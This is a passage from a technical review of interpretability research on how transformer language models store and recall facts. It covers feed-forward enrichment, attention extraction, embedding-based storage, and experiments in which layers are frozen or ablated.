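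*Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) used the same Llama model but zeroed windows of feed-forward layers while the model produced factual answers. The damage was greatest at layers 12–18, entirely outside the range found with the drug questions. In Mistral, a model of similar size, it was greatest at layers 20–26. The two studies used different prompts and interventions, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither result is enough to conclude that Llama stores its facts in that range.

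### What happened to the second site in LLaDA

The October 2026 study by Guo, Mao and Guo went further and tested single layers as well as windows of layers. They corrupted prompts to LLaDA-8B by masking the subject, then restored values at its position. A score of 1 means that the answer's probability fully recovered. With windows of ten layers, they saw two peaks, at layers 0–8 and 18–25, and both came mostly from feed-forward layers. When they restored one layer at a time, only the attention in layer 0 stood out. No single feed-forward layer scored above about 0.03, so the second peak came from many small effects combined.

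A blocking test supports this reading. Restoring the early layers recovered 0.946 of the effect, but only 0.019 if the late layers stayed corrupted. Restoring the late layers worked equally well whether or not the early ones stayed corrupted. That is what we would expect if the late layers pass on something that the early ones have already produced. It left the early block to explain:

| Restored at the subject in LLaDA-8B | Share of the effect recovered |
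|---|---|
| Attention in layer 0 | 0.238 |
| Feed-forward layer 0 | −0.015 |
| Feed-forward layers 1–8 | 0.781 |
| Attention in layer 0 and feed-forward layers 1–8 | 0.943 |
| Everything in layers 0–8 | 0.936 |

The feed-forward layers score higher than attention, but their 0.781 includes everything they could compute only with attention's help, because the restored outputs come from a clean run. The two scores add up to 1.019, more than the 0.943 reached by restoring both parts together, so the contributions partly overlap and the scores aren't separate shares of the fact.

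Guo, Mao and Guo also restricted which tokens the subject's tokens could attend to in layer 0. Attending only to the words that state the relation, such as "is located in", preserved 84% of the attention effect, compared with 21% for attending only to the subject's own tokens. So the feed-forward layers in LLaDA use a mixture of the subject and the relation for their lookup. GPT-2 XL can't form this mixture at the subject in "The Space Needle is in downtown", because the subject's tokens can't attend to later words. Its attention heads can still combine the tokens of a name, or bring in earlier context, before the feed-forward layers act.

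Meng and colleagues' claim holds up only as a claim about a group of layers. Feed-forward layers in the lower and middle part of the model, working together on the subject, seem necessary for turning a name into information that leads to the answer. The experiment that held their outputs at corrupted values is good evidence for this, and it did not restore a window of outputs. But the evidence does not show that these layers hold the fact by themselves, since they depend on what attention and the embeddings supply. There is even less support for the idea that a fact sits in one layer. ROME shows that a single matrix can override what the rest of the model contributes, but the old fact may still be in the model.

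## How feed-forward layers and attention divide the recall of a fact

In Meng and colleagues' account of GPT-2 XL, feed-forward layers add the subject's properties and attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. But a subject has many properties, and completing a prompt requires only one. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) investigated how the model selects the right one.

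They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that the model completes correctly. For example, the correct completion of "Beats Music is owned by" is " Apple".

### From "Beats Music" to "Apple" in three steps

The first step happens at "Music", the last token of the subject and the first position that can attend to the whole name. To see what information builds up there, Geva and colleagues projected the residual stream onto the vocabulary at every layer and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. Excluding common words, they counted how many of these appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In the embeddings, even the subject token with the highest share averaged only 19% in GPT-2 XL and 29% in GPT-J. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark".

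To find out which components add these tokens, the researchers zeroed the outputs of ten consecutive layers at the last subject token. Removing early feed-forward outputs lowered the share at layer 40 by about 88%, while removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. They call this step enrichment, and it seems to add loose associations as well as facts. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

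The tokens of "Beats Music" can't attend to the words after them, so their representations can't yet reflect which attribute the prompt will ask for. The second step brings information about the relation, here ownership, to the final position. Geva and colleagues detected this step by blocking attention from the final position to chosen tokens in nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL or five of GPT-J. They set the attention scores for those tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives the tokens a weight of zero. Blocking the tokens outside the subject cut the probability of the answer by 35–45%. Blocking the subject's tokens cut it by up to 60%, but this effect peaked in later layers than the first. Information about the relation therefore reaches the final position before information about the subject, even in prompts that put the two in a different order.

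Blocking closes only the direct route, so information from "Music" could still have reached "owned" in an earlier layer and been passed on from there. Blocking several layers at once makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

In the third step, attention heads at the final position extract the attribute from the enriched subject representation. Geva and colleagues projected each attention layer's output onto the vocabulary and counted an extraction whenever the top token was the model's answer. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer extracted the answer on 68.2% of the prompts, while at least one feed-forward layer did so on 31.3%. They repeated the count while restricting what the final position could attend to.

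| Tokens the final position could attend to | Prompts with an extraction by attention |
|---|---|
| All | 68.2% |
| Last subject token and the final token itself | 44.4% |
| Subject only | 31.5% |
| Everything except the subject | 30.2% |

The heads help select the attribute from the subject's vector. When an extraction occurred, the attribute ranked about 1,000th on average in the projection of that vector, and attention moved it to first place. The heads also depend on enrichment, since the extraction rate fell by up to half when the researchers gave the attention layers the subject's vectors from early in the model.

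### Facts in the weights of the extracting heads

If the answer ranks only 1,000th in the subject's vector, the attention head may supply some of the knowledge itself. Geva and colleagues tested this with the output-value tables that Elhage and colleagues had used for attention-only models. For each extraction, they checked whether any head's table gave the attribute one of its ten highest scores for any token of the subject. This was true for 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, these subject-to-attribute mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24–45, and the most frequently used heads contained hundreds of them. The model therefore keeps some facts in attention heads as well as in feed-forward layers.

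The percentages are hard to interpret, though. The tables start from plain embeddings, whereas the heads read enriched vectors, so the test could miss mappings that the heads do apply. It could also count heads that store no facts, since a head that only copies "Honda" from the subject "Honda Aviator" would pass. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that 62.3% of the subjects contain the answer in a set of 10,000 CounterFact prompts selected for GPT-2 small. The share was 29% in the set selected for Pythia 6.9B, so the problem is probably smaller for a better model.

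In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) avoid this problem by testing relations such as country to capital, where copying gives the wrong answer. They searched the tables of six models, the largest of them Llama 3.1 70B, for 20 relations. A head counted as implementing a relation if the right token was among its top 10 (25 for the Llama models) for at least 15% of the pairs. Zeroing the heads that scored highest for country to capital reduced one model's accuracy at naming capitals from 97% to zero, but hardly changed its accuracy on other tasks. Removing random heads instead left its accuracy at naming capitals at 95%.

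This is strong evidence that the heads are necessary and that their weights hold at least part of the mapping. The 15% threshold is low, so a single head may cover only a minority of countries. Countries are also an easy case, because the token "France" alone identifies the subject.

### The same division in newer models

By 2026 this account had become standard. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) calls a very similar sequence of steps a "canonical picture". *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) adds that enrichment and extraction can also happen at the relation's tokens when they follow the subject, and that several layers can do the same enrichment work. A later section discusses this redundancy.

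Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested the first step in 17 models, with 100 facts for each. When they zeroed the outputs of five consecutive layers at the last subject token, early feed-forward layers mattered most in most of the GPT and Llama models. In most of the Qwen 2.5 models, zeroing early attention badly damaged recall. They conclude that Qwen stores many facts in early attention layers.

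Another of their tests gave a different result. They restored a clean vector in a corrupted run, as Meng and colleagues had, and held either the attention or the feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values in the layers where the effect was most concentrated. The table shows how much of the restored effect was lost.

| Model | Attention held | Feed-forward held |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
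| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, Qwen depends on its feed-forward layers as much as Llama does. Choe and colleagues distrust the measure for attention because information can bypass a blocked layer. But zeroing early attention also stops information about a name's earlier tokens from reaching its last token, and a feed-forward layer that receives only "Jordan" can't retrieve facts about Michael Jordan. So early attention could be essential in Qwen without storing any facts.

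The same pattern extends, with exceptions, to models that take images. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports the same two sites in every language model it tested, early layers at the subject's tokens and middle-to-late layers at the end of the prompt. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B used a similar pathway when the subject was pictured rather than named. Three LLaVA models, built by adding vision to existing language models, did not. The original language models used early feed-forward layers to recall facts about a named subject, but the LLaVA models failed to use those layers for a pictured one.

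### Looking up an athlete's sport

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts by a Google DeepMind team, tries to explain one such lookup in terms of individual neurons. The team studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. The prompts had the form "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", preceded by an example about golf. The team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

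Names of people suit this purpose because the model has to combine their tokens. A lookup that simply adds a score for each token can't do it. For any such score $f$,

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

If the two real players both score 3 for basketball, the two made-up names must score 6 in total, so at least one of them also looks like a basketball player. Only a nonlinear step can single out the right combinations.

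The post on simplifying the circuit, also from Google DeepMind, works backwards from the answer. The researchers patched one component at a time, letting the change reach only the output, and found that a few attention heads do most of the direct work. These heads mostly attend to the last token of the name. The most important is L16H20, which is head 20 of layer 16, and several of the others get much of their effect from reading what L16H20 wrote there. Multiplying its output-value matrix by the unembedding vectors for the three sports gives a classifier that needs no training:

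$$\text{sport scores} = W_U^{\text{sports}}\; W_{OV}^{16,20}\; x_{\text{last name token}}$$

This classifier replaced all of the model's processing of the name from layer 16 onwards, and accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. When applied to earlier layers, it reached about 90% accuracy by layer 6. It also worked fairly well when the input contained only the name, so the model looks up the sport even without a question about it. This supports the view that enrichment doesn't depend on the relation.

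The team then removed more of the model. With no text before the name, and with every attention output from layer 2 onwards replaced by its average, the circuit still reached up to 94% accuracy, or 85% if the lookup stopped at layer 6. Attention does its part in layers 0 and 1, where it brings the first name to the position of the last name. Pythia's parallel design makes this stage simple, because the first feed-forward layer sees only the current token and so acts as a second embedding. For names of two tokens, the joined name is roughly a sum of two table entries:

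$$x \approx e_{\text{first}}(\text{Michael}) + e_{\text{last}}(\text{Jordan})$$

Feed-forward layers 2 to 6 turn this sum into a vector from which L16H20 can read the sport. That version of the circuit produced the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes. Guessing among the three possible sports would be right about a third of the time, but the result is still impressive for five layers taken from a general language model.

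### What the neurons did not explain

The team could say what layers 2 to 6 do but not how they do it. The next post from Google DeepMind tests two explanations. In the first, many neurons each recognise a few full names in a single step and write out everything the model knows about those people. Three results count against this:

- Cutting the connections between the feed-forward layers hurt performance, so later layers use something that earlier ones compute.
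- The neurons that mattered for one fact about Michael Jordan were mostly not the ones that mattered for another. Among nine facts, the only pair with a moderate correlation was two dates, the year he entered the NBA draft and the year he played in the Olympics.
- Neurons that feed the readout head mostly don't do the combining themselves.

For the third result, the researchers measured how much more strongly a neuron responds to a full name than its two parts would predict:

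$$\text{excess} = E(\text{Michael Jordan}) - E(\text{other Jordan}) - E(\text{Michael other}) + E(\text{neither})$$

If a neuron's average responses $E$ were 5, 2, 2 and 0, the excess would be 1, while a neuron that only added the tokens would score zero. In the median neuron, its own nonlinear function produced only about 23% of the excess, and the rest was already in its input.

In the second explanation, the first few layers scramble each name into a vector unlike that of any other name, even one that shares a token, and later layers look up the scrambled name. The layers do break up the sum of tokens, with most outputs 60–70% of the way to having no additive structure. But pure scrambling would leave no trace of the sport, and classifiers trained to predict the sport from each layer improved steadily from the start. The early layers also had larger outputs for known names than for unknown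 ones. The team rejected the strict version of this explanation and could neither confirm nor rule out a looser one.

One neuron in layer 5 did respond more to baseball players than to other athletes. Replacing its activity with its average raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Outside this task, it also fired on the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External links".

Nanda and colleagues think there may be little more to find. Tim Duncan's sport gives no clue to George Brett's, so a model has to memorise each pair, and nothing in training favours meaningful intermediate steps. The small memorising networks they trained for comparison were no easier to interpret. They recommend treating these layers as a large embedding table for whole names and studying how later layers use the entries. The 2026 readings of related concepts in Llama's neurons suggest that this view was too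 pessimistic for some facts, but they came from a different model and were based on the neurons' outputs. Nanda later called the results "fairly negative", though he still trusts this circuit analysis more than most studies of recall.

### Adding up several weak contributions

In the three-step account, the relation reaches the final position and determines which attribute the heads fetch. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found that much of the selection is cruder. They worked mainly with Pythia 2.8B, on prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Because a head's output is a sum over the tokens it reads, they could split its direct effect on the answer's logit into a part from the subject's tokens and a part from the relation's.

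They define a subject head as one whose average contribution from the subject is more than ten times its contribution from the relation. Such heads extract certain kinds of attribute whatever relation the prompt contains. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still promotes "basketball". A relation head has the opposite ratio and promotes many possible answers for the relation, such as many countries, with little regard for the subject. Mixed heads fall between the two limits and do both. The feed-forward layers at the final position behave much like relation heads, raising the scores of many countries without favouring the correct one.

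The correct answer is the one that belongs to both groups, attributes of the Colosseum and names of countries. These invented logit contributions show how the sum can find it:

| Source | " Italy" | " Rome" | " Spain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Mixed heads | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Feed-forward layers | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 6.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

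If these were the only three tokens, the subject heads alone would give " Italy" a probability of 36% and rank " Rome" first. The relation heads alone would give it 35% and rank " Spain" first. Together, the four sources would give it 84%. Adding the sources makes their errors matter less because the errors fall on different tokens, while every source contributes to the right answer.

Chughtai and colleagues require that several components push toward the same answer and that their contributions differ in kind, since two identical heads would only make the model more confident. They give the example of a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6 without needing a part that tests for this directly. One part adds 1 for even numbers, another adds 1 for multiples of 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The model answers yes when the total is positive, as it is for 12 (0.5) but not for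 8 or 9 (−0.5) or 7 (−1.5).

The blocking experiments therefore have two possible explanations. The relation may act as a query that steers the heads, as Geva and colleagues concluded, or it may directly raise the scores of plausible answers. Blocking the relation would make the answer less likely in either case. Both probably happen, because Chughtai and colleagues also saw cases where the relation changed what subject heads attended to.

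The three types of head depend partly on the choice of ten as the cut-off, and "mixed" covers every head that fits neither of the other two types. The dataset was small and handwritten, and a prompt counted as correct if the answer was among the model's top ten tokens. Early results also suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

### When the prompt contradicts a memorised fact

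A prompt can also make a wrong answer more likely. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall " Apple" or copy " Google" from the first sentence, the sort of repetition that induction heads continue. GPT-2 small gave the copied answer on 96% of 10,000 prompts and the memorised one on 4%. Pythia 6.9B gave the memorised answer on about 30%.

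Ortu and colleagues projected the output of every component at the final position and subtracted the memorised answer's logit from the copied answer's. Attention layers affected this difference more than feed-forward layers did, almost entirely in the second half of GPT-2 small. A few heads in layers 7 to 10 attended to " Google" and raised its logit. Two others, L10H7 and L11H10, supplied about 70% of the attention heads' total support for the memorised answer.

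Those two heads also attend to " Google" and lower its logit, rather than extracting " Apple" from the subject. Multiplying their attention to that token by five raised GPT-2 small's share of memorised answers from 4% to 50%, and removing the two heads lowered it from 4.1% to 0.7%. In Pythia, the same multiplication applied to three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%.

Suppressing the copied answer doesn't raise the memorised answer's logit, so the memorised answer wins only if its logit is already high enough. In the three-step account, that logit comes from the subject, through feed-forward enrichment and extraction by attention, while the copied answer's logit comes from the prompt through attention alone. Suppose that at the final position the copied answer, " Google", has a logit of 15.5 and the memorised answer, " Apple", has 15.0. Lowering " Google" by 1 makes the model answer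 " Apple", but if " the" has a logit of 15.2, the model answers " the" instead.

Campregher and colleagues confirmed this by changing the first sentence so that it stated the truth. If the heads targeted falsehoods, strengthening the heads should not have reduced accuracy. But when the researchers multiplied the heads' attention by ten, both GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B gave the right answer less than 70% of the time. The heads suppress copying whether the copied word is right or wrong.

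Campregher and colleagues also separated the prompts whose subject hints at the answer by containing it from the rest. With the heads strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 small gave the memorised answer on 71% of the prompts with a hint but 23% of those without. It gave neither answer on 45% of the prompts without a hint. Much of what looked like recall in GPT-2 small was therefore copying from another part of the prompt. Pythia relied less on hints. On prompts without one, strengthening the heads raised its share of memorised answers from about 30% to about 40%.

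Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found another flaw in the data. The 10,000 prompts were supposed to cover facts GPT-2 small could recall, but without the false sentence, the model ranked the true answer first on only 5,179 of them. After filtering the prompts properly, the researchers reproduced the main result, with a rise from 5% to 46%. The gain was concentrated in subjects like cars and computers, where product names often begin with the company's name.

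Rewording the prompt had about as much effect as changing the heads. When the second sentence became a question, "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2 small gave the memorised answer about half the time with no intervention. The prompts were selected to cover only facts the model had memorised. This makes sense if an induction mechanism does the copying, because the question no longer repeats the words before " Google".

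In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found the same competition but far less specialised heads. Switching off the main copying head, or strengthening the two heads that most favour the memorised answer by a factor of five, raised the share of memorised answers from 15% to no more than 22%. Larger models may spread the work over more heads, or projection onto the vocabulary may miss the important ones. Averages can also hide important heads. Campregher and colleagues found that head L24H5 in Pythia 6.9B favours the copied answer when the answer is a place and the memorised one when it is a language. Its average effect across the whole dataset was close to zero.

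## Facts stored in embeddings and attention

In the three-step account of recall, the embeddings identify the input tokens, and the feed-forward layers supply most of the information about them. A model could also store facts in the embeddings themselves, because every subject with its own token already has a row in the embedding table. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes trained one-layer models that work this way. Each subject's embedding contains all of the subject's attributes, and a small feed-forward layer selects the one requested in the prompt.

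### Two facts in one vector

Take two relations, birthplace and occupation, and treat "Ada Lovelace" as a single token. Every possible answer gets a code made of 1s and −1s. In this invented example, London is $(1,1,-1,-1)$ and mathematician is $(1,-1,1,-1)$. The subject's embedding is the two codes placed end to end, followed by a zero. The relation tokens are zero everywhere except in the last entry, which holds the relation's number:

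$$x_{\text{Ada}} = (\underbrace{1,1,-1,-1}_{\text{London}},\ \underbrace{1,-1,1,-1}_{\text{mathematician}},\ 0), \qquad r_{\text{birthplace}} = (0,\dots,0,1), \qquad r_{\text{occupation}} = (0,\dots,0,2)$$

The prompt is "Ada Lovelace" followed by "birthplace". Attention weights the two tokens equally and adds their vectors, so the last position now contains both codes and the number 1. The feed-forward layer then turns each entry $v$ of block $\ell$ into

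$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v - 2|\ell - j|) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-v - 2|\ell - j|)$$

where $j$ is the number of the relation. In block 1 there is nothing to subtract, so 1 comes out as $1 - 0 = 1$ and −1 comes out as $0 - 1 = -1$. In block 2 the layer subtracts 2 from numbers no larger than 1, and both terms are zero. Adding the blocks together leaves the code for London. The unembedding compares this with the code of every answer, which gives London a score of 4 and mathematician a score of 0. If the prompt had asked for the occupation, $j$ would be 2 and the London block would vanish instead.

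This feed-forward layer contains nothing about Ada Lovelace or London. To change her stored birthplace to Paris, an editor would rewrite the first block of her embedding and leave the layer unchanged.

### How large the vectors have to be

The theorem in "Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers" covers $N$ subjects, $R$ relations and $N$ possible answers that all the relations share. Each relation pairs every subject with a different answer. A one-layer transformer can get all $NR$ facts right with

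$$d = 6R\log_2 N + 1 \qquad \text{and a feed-forward width of order } R\log N$$

The dimension is the total length of $R$ blocks of $6\log_2 N$ entries each. Codes of that length can be chosen so that each scores $6\log_2 N$ against itself and at most $4.5\log_2 N$ against any other. For 4,096 subjects, a code has 72 entries, so the right answer scores 72 and no wrong answer scores above 54. Doubling the number of subjects adds six entries per relation. The feed-forward network in the proof has three weight matrices, one more than usual.

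The layers can stay this small because the facts are in the embedding table, which still has a row of $d$ numbers for every subject. The table holds about $6NR\log_2 N$ numbers, so the total parameter count is similar to that of a model with the facts in its layers. The model does less computation, though, because it reads only one row of the table per token, whereas an ordinary feed-forward layer uses every weight for each token.

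A second version of the proof has no feed-forward layer and uses one attention head per relation. If the prompt asks about a head's relation, the head attends to the subject and copies the matching block. Otherwise it attends to the relation token, whose blocks are empty. Both versions store the facts in the embeddings, but removing the selector would destroy recall in either one. An experimenter who relied on that ablation would therefore place the facts in the feed-forward layer in the first version and in attention in the second.

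### What training produced

A construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To see what models learn in practice, Ravfogel and colleagues trained them on facts involving 4,096 subjects and between 2 and 16 relations, drawn at random so that there were no patterns to learn. The models had fixed, equal attention weights and an ordinary feed-forward layer. In a control group, the embeddings stayed frozen at their random starting values while the rest of the model trained.

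With 16 relations, models with learned embeddings needed 128 dimensions to recall every fact, and models with frozen embeddings needed 512. The theorem's formula gives 1,153 dimensions, so it is a loose upper bound. At 128 dimensions, the feed-forward layer has about two weights for each of the 65,536 facts. Specifying one answer out of 4,096 takes up to 12 bits, so the layer would have very little capacity to spare if it had to store the facts by itself.

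The two groups also scaled differently. The researchers fixed the number of relations at eight, varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768 and looked for the smallest dimension that gave 95% accuracy. With learned embeddings, this dimension rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of subjects doubled. With frozen embeddings, it rose in proportion to the number of subjects when there were 64 neurons, and in proportion to the square root of the number of subjects when the number of neurons could grow with the dimension. In both frozen cases, the number of feed-forward weights grew in proportion to the number of facts, as one would expect if those weights have to hold the facts.

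A linear map could read each attribute from the learned embeddings almost perfectly, even for subjects not used to fit the map. When the researchers used the same maps to change one attribute in a subject's vector, the model gave the new answer for that relation and mostly kept its old answers for the others.

For the most direct test of the selector, Ravfogel and colleagues then froze the trained model, including its feed-forward layer, and drew a new set of random facts. For each subject, they calculated the shortest vector that the linear maps would decode into the new attributes, and put it in the embedding table. The model answered many of the new questions correctly without retraining. If the feed-forward layer had memorised the old facts, the model would have scored at chance, as the models trained with frozen embeddings nearly did.

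Storing facts in the input embedding table makes it hard to answer questions such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" in one pass. The embedding of x can encode who the wife is, but the wife's mother is stored in the wife's own row, which the model reads only when the wife is an input token. Either the embedding of x must contain the answer to every possible chain of questions, which means $R^k$ answers for $R$ relations and $k$ steps, or the layers must store the facts. If the model writes out the intermediate answer, that answer becomes an input token and the model reads its row. With 2,048 subjects, 16 relations and chains of four steps, models that wrote out each step were nearly perfect. Without the written steps, accuracy fell sharply as the chains grew longer.

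### Errors when the vectors are too small

When the dimension is too low, the blocks have to overlap, so the selector should sometimes return a mixture of the subject's attributes. With 16 relations and 24 to 48 dimensions, 78–84% of the wrong answers were other attributes of the right subject, compared with the 0.37% expected if wrong answers were random. At 48 dimensions, the model assigned 36% of its probability to the right answer and 34% to the same subject's other attributes.

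This error made up 39% of mistakes in models with frozen embeddings, compared with 84% in models of similar accuracy whose embeddings weren't frozen. But 39% is still about a hundred times the chance rate, so these errors alone don't show where a model stores its facts.

Most of these errors in the small models were mistakes about the relation. Only about 3% involved returning the right kind of attribute from a similar subject. Ravfogel and colleagues compare the errors to the hallucinations of large models, which may give one capital city in place of another, but the comparison doesn't fit very well because naming the wrong country's capital is a mistake about the subject. Large models can also rule out "mathematician" as a birthplace, whereas in the synthetic task any answer can belong to any relation.

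### Weaker signs in pretrained models

The same team looked for this structure in five pretrained models with up to about 14 billion parameters. For each relation, they trained a linear probe to turn the subject's vector into the unembedding vector of the answer's first token. They scored the probes by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a right answer ranked first, 1/2 for one ranked second, and so on. For facts about people, the average score was 0.44 from the input embeddings and 0.69 from the best layer, which was usually in the second half of the model. Scores rose through the layers in the same way on facts taken from Wikipedia.

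So the input embeddings contain some information, but perhaps not many facts about individuals. The relations for people included gender, religion and main language, and a surname like "Rossi" suggests a language and a country of birth even to someone who has never heard of the person. The rise through the layers is consistent with the enrichment of the subject token that Geva and colleagues described. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their evidence is correlational, since they tested the mechanism by intervention only in the synthetic models.

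Tokenisation is one reason the small models' results may not hold for large ones. An ordinary embedding table has no single row for "Michael Jordan" because the name spans more than one token. When the team trained a one-layer model on sentences about real entities, with one token per word, a probe on the embeddings was right 71% of the time. Giving each entity a single token raised this to over 97%. A large model would first have to combine the tokens into a vector for the whole name. Nanda and colleagues found that Pythia does this in its early layers.

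### Where the facts go if the embeddings are fixed

Earlier theory had ruled out storage in the embeddings by giving every token a fixed random vector. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, started with a single matrix. To link each input $x$ to an output $f(x)$, it adds up one term per association:

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^{\top}$$

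Here $e_x$ is the embedding of $x$, with length 1, and $u_{f(x)}$ is the unembedding vector of its answer. As in the constructed layers of Garcia and colleagues, overlaps between the vectors add noise, but the right answer still scores highest as long as the number of associations stays below about $d^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Since the matrix has $d^2$ entries, the number of associations it can store is roughly proportional to its size.

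Attention's value and output matrices can work like this, and a feed-forward layer can work similarly. Nichani and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can recall every fact if either its attention parameters or its feed-forward parameters grow in proportion to the number of facts, again up to logarithmic factors. The model always needs some attention parameters to find the subject and the relation among irrelevant tokens. The proof assumes that no answer belongs to two relations, so London couldn't be both a birthplace and a workplace. Ravfogel and colleagues dropped that assumption, which is why their model needs a selector.

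These results show that either component can hold the facts, but not which one training will use. Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, analysed the first few steps of training and found that both kinds of model can reach near-optimal capacity when prompts are short. Longer prompts require more training examples or larger vectors. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024) compared one-layer models with equal numbers of parameters and found that accuracy grew linearly with size in the attention-only model but not in the one with a feed-forward layer.

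Storing a fact and learning to use it can also be separate steps. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, built a feed-forward layer that already held the facts, froze it and trained only attention. Given a prompt such as "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?", the model had to infer the relation from the examples and answer for the last name. Attention only had to learn which positions to combine, and eight training sequences were often enough for high accuracy.

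### Training models with parts missing or frozen

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage in deeper models with learned embeddings. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with six attributes such as a birth date and an employer. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it had stored. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, even with every feed-forward layer removed.

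Removing the feed-forward layers would still reduce a standard layer's capacity by two thirds at the same rate per parameter, because they hold two thirds of its parameters. These models, like the attention-only models of Elhage and colleagues, were also built without feed-forward layers, so the result doesn't show where a complete model stores its facts.

The type of layer mattered more for rarer facts. With 100 appearances per fact, removing the feed-forward layers cut the capacity per parameter by a factor of more than 1.5, though shrinking them had almost no effect. This may mean that feed-forward layers help a model learn facts quickly, while attention can catch up with enough repetition. Using gated feed-forward layers lowered capacity by a factor of up to 1.3 at 100 appearances, which Allen-Zhu and Li attribute to less stable training. Splitting each feed-forward layer into 32 experts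 lowered capacity by a factor of only 1.3 at 1,000 appearances, even though the model used under 9% of its parameters for each token.

The evidence for attention is weaker in experiments that freeze part of the model. Dong, Noci and colleagues trained small models with some weights fixed at their random starting values in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025), first titled "Attention Retrieves, MLP Memorizes". In one variant they froze the feed-forward layers. In another they froze the query and key matrices, the matrices that control which tokens a head attends to. Those heads could still respond to the text because their input vectors changed during training. A third variant used the same random attention pattern for every input.

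The memorisation task had 262,144 random associations, each containing 9 bits of information. In the retrieval task, the model had to find a value in a prompt that listed up to 30 pairs.

| Variant | Memorisation accuracy | Bits per trained parameter | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything trained | 100% | 2.98 | 100% |
| Feed-forward layers frozen | 19% | 1.13 | 100% |
| Queries and keys frozen | 69% | 2.25 | 97% |
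| Fixed random attention pattern | 67% | 2.18 | 11% |

Freezing the feed-forward layers ruined memorisation and left retrieval intact, while fixing the attention pattern had nearly the opposite effect. Attention clearly helps with memorisation too, since freezing the queries and keys removed only 8% of the trainable parameters but lowered accuracy by 31 percentage points. Dong and colleagues conclude that attention and the feed-forward layers work together to store the associations.

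The 1.13 bits per parameter is hard to reconcile with the 2 bits that Allen-Zhu and Li found without any feed-forward layers. Unlike a missing layer, a frozen one still adds the output of random weights to the residual stream, which the trained parts have to compensate for. The amount of training may also matter, as it did for the biographies. Embeddings were trainable in all four variants, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining storage was in them.

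On ordinary text, a set of educational web pages, freezing the queries and keys raised the loss only from 3.05 to 3.16 nats, and induction heads still formed. With the fixed random attention pattern, the loss was 4.08 nats.

### Lookup tables added on purpose

Some newer architectures store information in embedding-like tables by design. The simplest version gives each token a vector at every layer, in addition to its usual input embedding. Google's Gemma 3n has per-layer embeddings of this kind. Looking up a row takes very little computation, so the tables can be large. But each token gets the same row in every context, even though "python" needs different associations in an article about snakes than in a programming manual.

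*MoME* (Li, Sigal and Liao, 2026) addressed this by giving each token several rows and using the residual stream to select among them. The selected rows are added to the values that attention heads copy. In models with about 286 million parameters, half of them in the table, the loss on new text was 0.8611 bits per byte, compared with 0.8633 when each token had one fixed set of rows. The gain is small, though several times larger than the variation between training runs. For words like "python" and "bank", the model tended to use different rows for different meanings.

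Engram, a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek, looks up short phrases instead. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe how it works. At each position, the model takes the last two and the last three tokens and converts each group into row numbers with a hash function, a fixed formula that always gives the same numbers for the same phrase. Different phrases sometimes share a row, so the model does several lookups with different formulas and joins the results into one vector $e$. A gate then compares $e$ with the residual stream $h$:

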